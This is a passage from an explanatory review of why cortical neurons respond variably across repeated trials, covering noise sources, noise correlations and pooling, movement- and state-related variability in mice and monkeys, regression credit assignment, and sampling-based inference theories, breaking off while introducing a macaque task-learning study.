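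The spike counts also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean for constant current and 5% for fluctuating current. For a neuron that fires 13 spikes, that gives Fano factors of about 0.13 and 0.03. Mainen and Sejnowski conclude that neurons could carry information in their spike timing, but add that this does not prove the brain uses spike timing that way.

The experiment rules out the idea that cortical neurons fire at random whatever their input. Shadlen and Newsome do not hold that idea, and they cite the result as support for their own view. Their model neuron is deterministic, and its variability comes from its inputs. Mainen and Sejnowski injected the same fluctuations on every trial, but in a living brain the fluctuations may differ from trial to trial, for three main physical reasons.

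The first source of noise is the ion channels, proteins that let current through the neuron's membrane. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains that heat makes them open and close at random. The channels that produce spikes were working normally in Mainen and Sejnowski's slices, so their noise must have been small there. *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* attributes a larger effect to channels. When background noise accompanied the neurons' input, their spike timing became less precise, and the paper attributes about half of that loss to channels. But the study measured this share by applying the noise just before the input, so the loss may partly reflect the state that earlier current had left the channels in. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks channel noise second,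 after noise from the synapses.

A spike that reaches a synapse often releases no transmitter, the chemical that affects the next neuron. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) put the chance of release between two large neurons of the deep cortex at about 50% in slices and about 10% in the living brain. Suppose a neuron fires exactly 20 spikes on every trial, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing release at a synapse. The number of releases then averages 2, with a variance of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 and a Fano factor of 1.8 / 2 = 0.9. This is close to the Fano factor of 1 for a Poisson process, even though the neuron's spike count never varies.

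The third source is the network, which can amplify small differences. Nolte and colleagues simulated a patch of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, saved its complete state and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as they would ever get. The researchers then removed all the randomness and added a single spike to one neuron. The activity still ended up almost completely different, although it took longer. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to tiny changes chaos. When the researchers stopped the network from feeding changes back to its neurons, the extra spike had only a small and brief effect.

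These sources can easily scramble the timing of spikes, but they may not explain the variability of spike counts. Most neurons in the simulation had Fano factors far below 1, probably because neurons and synapses that have just been active respond less for a while, which evens out the counts. Nolte and colleagues conclude that Poisson-like counts do not arise within a patch of cortex of this size. The patch produced spikes with millisecond precision for a short time after input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. If the simulation is right, much of the variability in spike counts must come from outside the patch. It could be noise from other areas or signals the experimenter did not measure.

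### How much pooling can remove

If single neurons are noisy, averaging over many of them should help, but only if their noise is at least partly independent. Suppose N neurons each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a noise correlation of c. The variance of their sum contains N variances of 1 and N(N − 1) covariances of c. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

(1 + (N − 1)c)/N = c + (1 − c)/N.

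The second form separates the shared noise, which stays at c no matter how many neurons the brain averages, from the private noise, which shrinks as N grows.

| Neurons averaged | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between neurons, averaging over 100 neurons instead of 10 removes almost half of the remaining variance, but increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 removes very little. Even the average of a million such neurons would be slightly less precise than the average of ten independent ones.

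Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons while repeating the same stimuli, and found an average noise correlation of 0.12. They wanted to explain why single neurons often detect faint stimuli about as well as a trained observer, who has many neurons to draw on. Averaging 100 independent neurons would improve the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. With a correlation of 0.12, the improvement is only 2.8-fold, and adding more neurons cannot raise it above 1/√0.12, or about 2.9. Zohary and colleagues conclude that weak correlations can severely limit how well a pool of neurons signals a stimulus, which would help to explain why observers do not perform much better than single neurons.

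The correlation explains only part of the puzzle, because even with it observers should be almost three times as sensitive as a typical neuron in the pool. Shadlen and Newsome suggest that the pooling itself adds noise. The formula applies only to a plain average of neurons with the same tuning, and a decoder that weights neurons by their covariance can sometimes do better.

Shadlen and Newsome infer that the cortex pools roughly 50 to 100 neurons, because larger pools would add almost no precision. Pooling mainly saves time. With a correlation of about 0.2 between neurons, 100 neurons estimate a firing rate as precisely in one typical interval between spikes as a single neuron does in five.

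Shared noise may also help to explain why the Fano factor stays roughly constant across areas. When a neuron averages a large pool of inputs with correlation c, the average has about a fraction c of the variance of a single input. The neuron then adds its own irregularity, with a variance that Shadlen and Newsome put at 0.64 times the mean. If inputs and outputs have the same Fano factor F, then F = 0.64 + cF. With c = 0.2, this gives F = 0.8, below the observed range of 1 to 1.5. A neuron that combines three separate pools receives three times as much shared noise, which raises F to 1.6, slightly above the range. But these figures depend heavily on c. With the measured correlation of 0.12, they fall to 0.73 and 1.0, so even the three-pool calculation reaches only the bottom of the range.

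### Uncontrolled variables and reference times

In *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, Masquelier (2013) argues that most of the variability might not be noise. An animal's attention, arousal, expectations and mental imagery differ from trial to trial, and their effects look random to an experimenter who controls only the stimulus. In *Variability of Neuronal Responses*, Chervyakov, Sinitsyn and Piradov (2016) call this "false" variability because it would disappear if researchers knew its causes.

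Masquelier adds that researchers may be measuring spike times from the wrong starting point. They usually measure from when the stimulus appears, but some neurons fire at a particular point in an ongoing brain rhythm. If the stimulus arrives at a different point in the rhythm on each trial, the spikes look scattered even when the neurons fire at precise times relative to one another.

Masquelier notes that trial-to-trial variability is often shared between neurons, lasts over many trials, increases at later stages of processing and falls when the animal pays attention. Random neurotransmitter release at millions of separate synapses should produce none of these patterns. The resulting noise should be independent from neuron to neuron, and a neuron that needs dozens of inputs to fire should average most of it out.

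Defenders of the noise view can answer parts of Masquelier's argument. Random noise becomes shared when one neuron sends it to many others. In Shadlen and Newsome's simulations, two neurons that shared about 30% of their inputs had a noise correlation within the measured range of 0.1 to 0.2. However, anatomical studies suggest that nearby neurons share only about 9% of their excitatory inputs. Shadlen and Newsome therefore add two other sources of correlation, noise from earlier stages and small eye movements, but eye movements are the kind of uncontrolled variable Masquelier has in mind. Averaging also removes less noise than Masquelier supposes if excitation and inhibition are balanced, because their averages cancel but their fluctuations remain. Masquelier accepts that feedback can spread random noise through a network, so the greater variability at later stages does not show which view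 is right.

The argument about rhythms applies more to the timing of spikes than to their number. If a rhythm has ten cycles in a one-second window, shifting it changes the spike count by at most about one cycle's worth. The same shift could matter much more in a 100-millisecond window.

The effects of attention and the slow changes over many trials are harder to explain as noise from synapses or channels, but they can still count as noise for a particular purpose. A change in arousal has a cause, but if it raises a neuron's firing rate and the readout has no separate measure of arousal, the readout's estimate of the stimulus will change even when the stimulus has not. Masquelier replies that the brain may compare neurons instead of averaging them, so that a change affecting all of them equally cancels out. Whether variability is harmful therefore depends partly on the readout, not only on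 whether the variability has a cause.

Some variability may even be useful to the animal, and averaging it away would hide that function. Chervyakov and colleagues describe a brain region controlling birdsong whose neurons fire variably while a young bird is learning and very consistently in adults. Researchers switched off the regions that feed into it and traced the variability to one of them, which suggests that the brain generates it to help the bird try out different sounds.

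### Variability in ageing mice

Since the second half of the twentieth century, researchers have proposed that thinking declines with age because neurons become noisier. *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task* tests part of this idea with 18,755 neurons in 16 brain regions of 149 mice, aged 3 to 20 months. The mice saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Older mice performed slightly worse. They were no slower on average, but their response times varied more.

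Before the pattern appeared, the Fano factor did not change with age. Between 160 and 260 milliseconds afterwards, it was higher in older mice, most clearly in the midbrain and one part of the thalamus. The Fano factor normally falls when a stimulus appears (variability quenching), and it fell less in older mice. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how long each mouse had trained and how fast its paw and nose were moving. Zang concludes in *Does the ageing brain become 'noisier'?* that the ageing brain does not become uniformly more variable, and notes that the study did not test whether the neural changes cause the less consistent behaviour.

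The Fano factor did not change with age before the stimulus, though one might expect it to rise if ageing made synapses and ion channels noisier everywhere. This doesn't rule out such an increase in noise, because in Nolte and colleagues' simulation, noisy synapses affected spike counts much less than spike timing. Higher firing rates are also unlikely to explain the rise in the Fano factor after the stimulus, since rates increased with age both before and after it.

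Weaker quenching need not mean more noise either. Masquelier points out that activity has no reason to be the same on every trial before a stimulus, because nothing has repeated yet. The Fano factor can fall after the stimulus simply because the trials now have something in common. The time from which spikes are counted may also matter. If some neurons fire when the mouse decides, and older mice decide at more variable times, spike counts in a fixed window after the stimulus will vary more, even if each decision produces exactly the same spikes. The controls for movement adjust for its speed and variability, which is not the same as counting spikes from the moment of the decision.

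We also cannot infer from a higher Fano factor how much information a population loses. If 100 neurons each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1, then 0.1 of each neuron's variance is shared and 0.9 is private. Raising the private part to 1.1 increases each neuron's variance by 20%, but increases the variance of their average only from 0.109 to 0.111. Raising the shared part to 0.3 instead also increases each neuron's variance by 20%, but almost triples the variance of the average, to 0.309. The study leaves noise correlations to future work, so its Fano factors are compatible with either case. Two earlier studies that it cites found higher noise correlations in old animals, but one used anaesthetised monkeys and the other recorded from only 11 mice.

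## The view that variability reflects unmeasured behaviour and brain state

If Masquelier's objection to the noise view is right, and attention, arousal and movement cause much of the variability in a neuron's responses, researchers should be able to predict some of the seemingly random variability by measuring them. Dividing the trials for one stimulus by any other measured variable can never raise the average variance within the groups, as in the earlier example of the mouse that ran on half the trials. Only experiments can show how far the unexplained variance shrinks, and why.

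### Ongoing activity, brain state and attention

The visual cortex is active before a stimulus appears. Arieli, Sterkin and colleagues (1996), in *Dynamics of Ongoing Activity*, imaged this activity in anaesthetised cats with a dye whose brightness follows the neurons' voltage. They predicted the response on a single trial as the sum of the activity pattern just before the response began and the average response to the stimulus. The predictions resembled the recorded responses, even though these varied greatly from trial to trial. In the equation r = f(s) + ε, much of ε was activity already under way when the stimulus arrived. Carandini also relates the variability to spontaneous changes in the state of the cortex, and notes that the neurons that send input to the visual cortex respond much more consistently.

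The cortex's electrical rhythms reflect its state, and they slow down when an animal is less aroused. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* distinguishes three states in the visual areas of mice, and divides each neuron's variance into a part it shares with other neurons and a Poisson-like part of its own. The shared part made up the largest percentage of the variance in the state with the slowest rhythms. The shared fluctuations also had fewer dimensions in that state (about 16) than in the state with the fastest rhythms (21). A noise correlation computed over a whole session therefore mixes several states, each with its own pattern of shared variability.

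Attention has a similar effect in monkeys. Cohen and Maunsell (2009), in *Attention improves performance primarily by reducing interneuronal correlations*, recorded dozens of neurons at once in V4, a mid-level visual area, while monkeys watched for a change in one of two striped patterns. When a monkey attended to the pattern the neurons responded to, their firing rates rose and their noise correlations fell. Cohen and Maunsell estimate that the lower correlations produced over 80% of the improvement in the population's sensitivity. The patterns were the same whichever one the monkey attended to, so the correlations cannot be fixed by how the neurons are wired together. Attention also varies within a condition, because a monkey told to watch the left side does not watch it equally well on every trial.

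Neurons' responses can vary even when the animal cannot move. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* analyses 154 neurons from 14 cats under anaesthesia and a paralysing drug. It scores each neuron's variability by comparing its responses to single showings of a film with its average response. Example scores range from 0.31 for a fairly consistent neuron to 0.87 for a very variable one. Body movements cannot have caused the differences between showings, but anaesthesia produces slow fluctuations of its own, so the results do not show how variable an alert animal's neurons would be if it kept still.

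### Movements that the task does not require

Animals in experiments rarely keep still. A mouse that licks a spout to report a decision also twitches its whiskers, flexes its hind legs and shifts its posture. Researchers have often assumed that such movements hardly affect the neural activity they study, or happen at random times, so that averaging over trials removes their effects. *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (Musall, Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) tested both assumptions.

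Their mice, with heads fixed in place, gripped handles to start a trial. Clicks or flashes then came from the left or the right, and after a one-second delay the mouse licked the spout on that side for water. In 11 mice, the researchers imaged the whole upper surface of the cortex through the skull, using a protein that glows when neurons are active. In separate recordings from 10 mice, they imaged more than 13,000 single neurons with a microscope. They also recorded spikes with electrodes in two mice that watched visual stimuli without doing a task. Two cameras and several sensors tracked the animals' movements.

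Musall and colleagues then used regression to predict the activity at every moment from a long list of variables. Some were events, such as a flash, a choice, a lick or a whisker movement. Each event had a separate weight at every time delay, so the model could capture late responses and responses with several phases. The other variables were continuous, such as pupil diameter and the 200 patterns that accounted for most of the variation in the video. Each of these had a single weight, so the model would miss delayed effects.

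A model with this many predictors can easily fit chance patterns. In ordinary regression, 200 columns of random numbers will explain about 20% of the variance in 1,000 independent data points. Musall and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and scored the model only on data left out of the fit. The table gives the percentage of variance each group of variables explained in a model of its own, and the percentage the full model lost without that group.

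| Variables | Whole cortex, alone | Whole cortex, unique | Single neurons, alone | Single neurons, unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task events | 17.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| Movements the task requires | 17.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 1.2 |
| Other movements | 38.3 | 17.8 | 32.6 | 21.2 |
| All together | 41.2 | | 37.0 | |

Movements that the task did not require predicted far more of the neural activity than anything else did. The pattern was similar in every cortical area the researchers examined, and it held in a harder task and when they removed all the continuous variables from the model.

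These percentages are shares of the total variance in the recordings, including the part that repeats on every trial. The task model captures whatever happens consistently at a given point in a trial, so the 82.4% it leaves unexplained in the whole-cortex data is trial-to-trial variability. Adding the unrequired movements to this model explained another 23.8 percentage points, or about 29% of the trial-to-trial variability (23.8/82.4). That is a large share for something most experiments never measured, but most of the variability remains unexplained.

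The other 14.5 of the 38.3 points came from movements that happened at regular times in the trial. Averaging leaves their effects in the estimated signal. In a frontal area that helps to control licking, for example, average activity rose smoothly through the second half of the trial. Musall and colleagues' model divided the rise into three overlapping parts: one related to the stimuli, one to unrequired movements during the delay, and one to the licking itself. An experimenter who saw only the average might take the rise for a decision gradually forming. Over ten weeks of training, the unrequired movements became less frequent and more regular, so averages alone may be especially misleading in expert animals.

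### How regression divides the credit

The figures for each group alone add up to 73.2% in the whole-cortex data, but the full model explains only 41.2%. The groups overlap because a mouse licks after it sees a flash, so a model that includes only flashes also predicts some of the activity that accompanies licking. To measure a predictor's unique contribution, Musall and colleagues shuffled its values in time and found how much worse the model became. *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* removes the predictor and refits the model for the same purpose. The unique contributions add up to 24.3%, and regression cannot assign the remaining 16.9 points of the full model's 41.2% to any one group.

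A small example shows how strongly the credit depends on the other predictors. Suppose that running speed and pupil size each correlate at 0.5 with a neuron's response, and at 0.8 with each other. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations with the response and ρ is the correlation between the predictors, then together they explain

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2ρr₁r₂) / (1 − ρ²) = (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.40) / 0.36 ≈ 0.28.

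Running and pupil size each explain 25% of the variance alone, but only about 3% uniquely. A researcher who measured only running would attribute 25% to it. Adding pupil size to the model would reduce running's unique share to about 3%, even though the mouse and the neuron had not changed. A low unique share can therefore mean either that a predictor is irrelevant or that another predictor contains nearly the same information.

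Researchers can also assign credit to predictors in sequence. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* first subtracts the average response to each stimulus, then uses the pupil to predict what remains, and then uses the activity of other neurons. In the running example, whichever predictor came first would get 25% and the other would get 3%. Because the stimulus comes first, any change in the pupil that the picture reliably causes counts as part of the visual response. The study computes the stimulus's share as the variance of the trial averages divided by the total variance. With few repeats, this overstates the share because the averages still contain noise. For the neuron in the earlier example, with a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 16, four repeats would give a share of 8/20, or 40%, when the true share is 20%.

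A predictor's unique contribution can even be larger than what it explains alone. Suppose a neuron's activity depends on the animal's arousal but not on the brightness of the screen, while the pupil responds to both. Brightness alone predicts nothing about the neuron, but it lets the model correct the pupil measurement for the effect of light, which gives a better measure of arousal. If the pupil correlates at 0.5 with the neuron and at −0.6 with brightness, the two together explain 0.25/0.64, or 39%, of the neuron's variance. The pupil alone explains 25%, so the unique contribution of brightness is 14%.

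### Movement and vision in the same neurons

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, first studied activity in the mouse visual cortex without visual stimuli. They recorded more than 10,000 neurons at once, sometimes in complete darkness, while filming the animals' faces. To separate shared activity from the noise of single neurons, they divided the neurons into two groups and looked for patterns in one group that correlated with patterns in the other. Noise that is independent between the groups averages out, as it does when responses from separate trials are multiplied.

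The shared activity had many dimensions, and part of it followed what the mouse was doing, such as running, whisking, sniffing or grooming. Different neurons followed different movements. In an informal summary, Stringer and Pachitariu said they could predict about half of the activity from movements, in the visual cortex and in every other area they examined. This figure is not directly comparable with the 32.6% that Musall and colleagues found for single neurons, because Stringer and colleagues concentrated on activity that many neurons share, and leaving out each neuron's private noise raises the percentage explained.

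The movement-related activity continued when pictures appeared, and the visual responses added to it, mostly along separate dimensions of the population's activity. In a simple case with two neurons, running might add two spikes to both, while changing the picture adds two spikes to one and takes two from the other. If one neuron's count is plotted against the other's, running and the picture move the response along perpendicular diagonals. The sum of the counts depends only on running, and the difference only on the picture. Running therefore makes each neuron alone look like an unreliable guide to the picture, but it would not affect a readout that used the difference.

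Two random directions in a space of 10,000 neurons are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so even unrelated signals would look separate. The separation therefore does not show that the brain arranged the two kinds of signal to avoid interference. It is evidence against one simple explanation of the variability, that arousal only multiplies every neuron's visual response by a common gain, because the fluctuations would then lie along the visual responses themselves.

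Stringer and Pachitariu call the purpose of these movement signals "a bit of a mystery". They suggest that the signals help the brain notice when a particular action and a particular stimulus occur together, which could be useful if the combination predicts a reward or a danger. Testing this idea would require removing the signals from the visual cortex, not just recording them, and checking whether the mouse becomes worse at learning such combinations.

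### Activity elsewhere in the cortex

A camera records only an animal's visible behaviour. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Global and local origins of trial-to-trial spike count variability in visual cortex*, examined whether activity in other brain regions would predict more of the variability. They filmed mice passively watching images while recording spikes in the primary visual cortex (V1). They also recorded either spikes from the anterior cingulate area (ACA), a region towards the front of the brain, or calcium signals across the upper surface of the cortex.

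Li and colleagues used a model based on reduced-rank regression to relate the many measurements to the many neurons. Ordinary regression from 200 measurements to 100 neurons needs 20,000 weights, one for each pairing. Reduced-rank regression first combines the measurements into a few summary signals, then predicts every neuron from those. With three summary signals, it needs 600 weights for the first step and 300 for the second. Having fewer weights makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. Predicting all the neurons from the same few signals also suits the question, because a signal that reaches V1 from outside would probably affect many neurons at once.

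Activity elsewhere in the cortex predicted significantly more of the variability in V1 than the mouse's behaviour did. Behaviour explained little of that variability beyond what activity in the other regions predicted.

This result can be consistent with the large unique contribution from movements that Musall and colleagues found, because the two models included different predictors. In Musall and colleagues' model, the other predictors were mainly task events, which contain little of the same information as movements. Li and colleagues' model included recordings of the brain that produced the movements. Movement could therefore have exactly the same effect on V1 in both experiments and still make very different unique contributions to the models' predictions. The brain recordings may also be better measures of the same thing, since they can register arousal or an intention to move that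 never becomes visible on camera. Consistent with this, ACA activity predicted V1 spike counts even on trials without overt behaviour.

Prediction alone can't show that ACA influences V1, because V1 might influence ACA, or a third region might drive both. Li and colleagues therefore used optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light, to change activity in ACA. Activity in V1 changed as well, which shows that ACA can influence V1. It is harder to tell how much of V1's everyday variability comes from ACA, because the imposed activity may be stronger or more synchronised than anything ACA normally produces.

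Some of the variability remained local. V1 neurons shared patterns of activity that neither the behaviour nor the recordings from other regions could predict. These patterns explained some of the variance above the Poisson level, but they were a minority of the shared variability. This fits Nolte and colleagues' simulation, in which a patch of cortex could not produce the usual variability of spike counts by itself. But what counts as local depends on where the researchers recorded. A signal from a deep structure that they did not record could reach many V1 neurons at once and look local. Activity in V1 that spread to the rest of the cortex would look global, even though it started locally.

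### From prediction to cause

A neuron whose firing is related to a whisker movement may help produce the movement, receive a copy of the motor command, or respond to sensations the movement causes. A change in arousal may also affect the whiskers and the neuron separately. Musall and colleagues doubt that arousal is the main explanation, because the movements had specific effects in specific places. After a whisker movement began, activity peaked at about 0.1 seconds in one area towards the back of the cortex and at about 0.3 seconds in the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers. In many sessions, the relation between the video and brain activity also had at least eight dimensions, too many for a single state such as arousal to explain.

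This precise timing also makes chance an unlikely explanation for the effects of brief movements. Chance is harder to exclude for slow changes, because two unrelated quantities that drift over a 40-minute session can correlate strongly. Musall and colleagues' model predicted slow fluctuations better than fast ones. Their control, which shuffled the data in time, cannot rule out a chance correlation between drifts, because shuffling also destroys the drift. Pairing each brain recording with the video from a different session would be a stricter test, since both would keep their drift.

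In monkeys, the relation between movement and activity in the visual cortex seems to be mostly sensory. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, filmed the faces and bodies of macaques while recording from several visual areas. The animals' movements did predict neural activity, but largely because they changed the image on the retina. Once the researchers took this into account, little of the effect remained. Part of the apparent variability was therefore an ordinary visual response to a retinal image that differed between trials, even when the stimulus was nominally the same.

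*Much higher covariation with foveation timing by superior colliculus* (2026) also finds only a weak link between V1 and behaviour. It measures how strongly neurons' responses to a visual target covaried with when the animal looked at it. This covariation was much weaker in V1 than in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps to direct the eyes. It was similar in V1's upper and deeper layers, so averaging across layers did not hide a strong effect in one of them. The findings in mice may therefore not apply to the visual cortex of primates, though this comparison involves only one kind of movement.

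Primates do have shared variability that is unrelated to vision. *Trial-by-trial inter-areal interactions in visual cortex* (Hidalgo, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2025) used activity in one visual area or layer to predict activity in another on single trials, and found such variability in both mice and macaques. Reviewers objected that the study included only one monkey and did little to identify the source of the shared signals. They also pointed out that the mouse and monkey recordings came from different parts of the visual system and used different techniques, so a difference between the results could not be attributed to species. *Dissecting the contribution of corticocortical projections to shared cortical variability* (Oude Lohuis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as unclear whether variability shared between areas reflects direct connections between them.

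All these models leave much of the variance unexplained, and some of that variance may still reflect behaviour or brain state. *Identification of interacting neural populations* observes that researchers apply the word "noise" to anything they do not understand or that they consider irrelevant. In Musall and colleagues' whole-cortex imaging, 58.8% of the variance was unexplained. Activity at 500 randomly chosen points on the image predicted nearly all the variance at the other points, so the unexplained variance cannot be noise that is independent from place to place. It may include movements that the cameras missed, delayed effects of the continuous variables, and internal states with no outward sign.

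For single neurons, more of the unexplained variability could be random. The mouse study of brain states found that the stimulus, behaviour and internal brain activity together explained 27% of the variance of single neurons, but 53% of the variance of the population average. Averaging removes much of the variability private to each neuron, which would explain at least part of the gap. This private variability may come from unreliable synapses or from unrecorded signals that reach only a few neurons.

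Shared variability also need not reflect the animal's behaviour or state. *Trial-by-trial variability in cortical responses exhibits scaling of spatial correlations* reports recordings of up to about 150 neurons at a time in V1 of seven awake, quietly resting mice. On each trial, neurons' departures from the population's response were correlated across the cortex, over distances that grew in proportion to the area observed. Simulated networks show the same pattern near a critical point, the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads without limit. A network's own dynamics can therefore produce highly organised variability without any signal about movement or arousal.

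## The view that variability comes from inference in the brain

Some neuroscientists attribute part of the variability to perception. An image on the retina usually has more than one possible cause. For example, a dark line could be the edge of an object or the edge of a shadow. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which the brain combines its input with its expectations to infer the likely causes. In the modern version, neurons in sensory cortex represent beliefs about those causes. A belief here is a probability, such as the probability that an edge at a certain angle is present, and the animal need not be aware of it.

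If this view is right, a neuron's response depends on expectations as well as on the image. Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *How One Glimpse Changes Our Neurons and What We See* describes recordings from single neurons in people who were learning to recognise puzzling black-and-white pictures. One brief look at the original photograph changed how the neurons responded to the same black-and-white picture. An experimenter who averaged over all the showings would count that change as trial-to-trial variability.

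### Responses as random samples

In the theory of neural sampling, neural activity at each moment represents one possible interpretation, drawn at random according to its probability. Suppose a blurred line could lean left or right, and the brain's evidence and expectations together make left 70% likely. A neuron that stands for "left" would then be active at 70% of moments, and one that stands for "right" at the other 30%. If neurons represented only the best guess, they would respond as "left" every time. Counting active as 1 and silent as 0, each sampling neuron has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and their noise correlation is −1. If a sharper line made left 99% likely, the variance would fall to about 0.01. In this theory, variability therefore reflects the brain's uncertainty, and later stages of the brain could use that information.

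Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, built a model of this kind for V1. It describes a small patch of an image as

image = z × (sum of features, each multiplied by its activation) + noise,

where the features resemble short striped patterns at different angles and z is the overall contrast. The brain has to work backwards from the image to the activations. The result is a posterior, the probability of each combination of activations given the image. It depends partly on the prior, the probability of each combination before the image appears. In the model, the voltages of all the neurons at one moment represent one sample from the posterior, and a new independent sample arrives about every 20 milliseconds.

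In a simplified version with one feature, let the feature's activation x have a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, let the noise also have a variance of 1, and let the image be y = zx + noise, where z is the contrast. If both distributions are bell-shaped and the brain knows z, the posterior has a mean of zy/(1 + z²) and a variance of 1/(1 + z²). The variance depends on the contrast but not on y, and falls from 1 for a blank screen (z = 0) to 0.5 at z = 1 and 0.1 at z = 3. Raising the contrast should therefore make neurons less variable, while rotating a pattern should mostly change their average responses.

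With a blank screen, the samples come from the prior, so spontaneous activity should reflect what the brain expects to see. At z = 3, the posterior mean has a variance of 0.9 across images. Adding the variance of 0.1 within each image gives 1, the variance of the prior. Spontaneous activity should therefore resemble the responses to many natural images pooled together.

Orbán and colleagues set most of the model's parameters from natural images. Four more parameters related the model's samples to voltages and spikes, and the researchers tuned only three of these to V1 recordings. The model reproduced several findings from cats, monkeys and ferrets. In awake macaques, the Fano factor fell as contrast rose, even after the researchers matched the average spike counts. The Fano factor stayed about the same across orientations. In ferrets, spontaneous activity resembled the pooled responses to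 natural films more closely than it resembled the responses to striped patterns or random blocks. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) provides further support from macaque V1.

The fall in variability when a stimulus appears is weaker evidence than these more specific patterns. *Task-evoked activity quenches neural correlations and variability across cortical areas* (Ito, Brincat and colleagues, 2020) reports that tasks reduce both variability and correlations in many parts of the cortex, and a network could do this without representing any probabilities. The fall is also small. Variance in V1 drops by less than half, although the stimulus takes an observer from knowing almost nothing about the image to being nearly certain. Orbán and colleagues reply that later stages of processing could turn a modest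 change in V1 into a very large change in confidence.

Sampling also takes time. During a 200-millisecond glance, a neuron's voltage provides about ten independent samples, enough for only a rough estimate of a probability. Orbán and colleagues note that many neurons could represent the same feature and so provide several samples at once.

Codes other than sampling can also represent uncertainty. In a probabilistic population code, the average responses represent both the best estimate and its certainty, and the variance stays in a fixed proportion to the mean. The Fano factor falls as contrast rises, which contradicts that fixed proportion. It is consistent, however, with *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, in which Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020) proposed that a neuron's average response represents a feature and the variability of its gain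 represents the uncertainty about that feature. They found that gain variability in macaque V1 and V2 followed the stimulus's uncertainty, largely regardless of what made the stimulus uncertain. Both this theory and sampling predict that variability increases with uncertainty, so a neuron's overall variance can't distinguish between them.

### Expectations as a source of shared variability

Orbán and colleagues assume that the posterior stays the same on every repeat. But an animal's expectations can change between repeats, which changes the posterior. In *Perceptual Decision-Making as Probabilistic Inference by Neural Sampling*, Haefner, Berkes and Fiser (2016) worked out how these changes should affect sensory neurons when an animal has to choose between two answers.

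Suppose a monkey has to decide whether a pattern leans clockwise or anticlockwise. Sensory neurons provide the evidence for the decision, but the developing decision should also affect the sensory neurons. The monkey's brain inferred clockwise features on earlier clockwise trials, so as it comes to believe that the present trial is clockwise, it should expect those features again. Feedback from decision areas should then raise the activity of the neurons that represent them. A slightly more clockwise pattern would produce nearly the same change, so the feedback pushes the population's activity along f′, the signal direction.

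If the belief varies between repeats of one pattern, many neurons vary together. Lange and Haefner (2022), in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, show that this adds a covariance approximately proportional to

var(π) × f′ᵢ × f′ⱼ,

where π is the believed probability of one answer and f′ᵢ is the slope of neuron i's tuning curve. Two neurons with slopes of the same sign become more positively correlated, and two with opposite slopes become more negatively correlated. The belief can vary because inference is imperfect. An animal may, for example, expect an answer because it was right on the last trial, even when the trials are unrelated.

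Lange and Haefner's proof assumes that the animal has fully learned the task, that the stimuli are close to the boundary between the two answers and vary little within each category, and that other noise is negligible. It does not assume sampling. When noise is substantial, the result still holds for codes in which an even mixture of two beliefs produces the average of the two responses. Some sampling codes and some non-sampling codes have this property.

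Before training, the brain has not learned to connect the neurons with the two answers, so this feedback should appear only as the animal learns. The classic view predicts the opposite, that learning and attention should reduce shared variability along f′, because it treats this variability as harmful noise.

An invented example shows how learning could increase redundancy without destroying information. Two neurons receive input from different halves of a pattern. Each responds with the true value s plus independent noise of variance 1, so each carries 1 unit of linear Fisher information, the squared slope divided by the variance. Together they carry 2. Suppose learning then makes both neurons respond with the average of their two original responses. The noise variance falls to 0.5, so each neuron alone carries 2 units. Together they still carry 2, because their responses are identical.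 Adding their individual information as if they were independent would give 4.

| | Neuron 1 alone | Sum of single neurons | Both together | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After sharing | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

An experimenter who recorded only neuron 1 would see its information double, although the pair had gained nothing.

### Two monkeys learning two tasks

Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested the two predictions in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* by recording from V4 while two macaques, R and G, trained for weeks. Each monkey learned to tell horizontal from vertical (the cardinal task) and one diagonal from the other (the oblique task), which gave four training epochs. The stimulus was a 1.6-second sequence of 16 noisy images in which one orientation was slightly stronger than the rest.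 The monkey then answered by looking at one of two targets.

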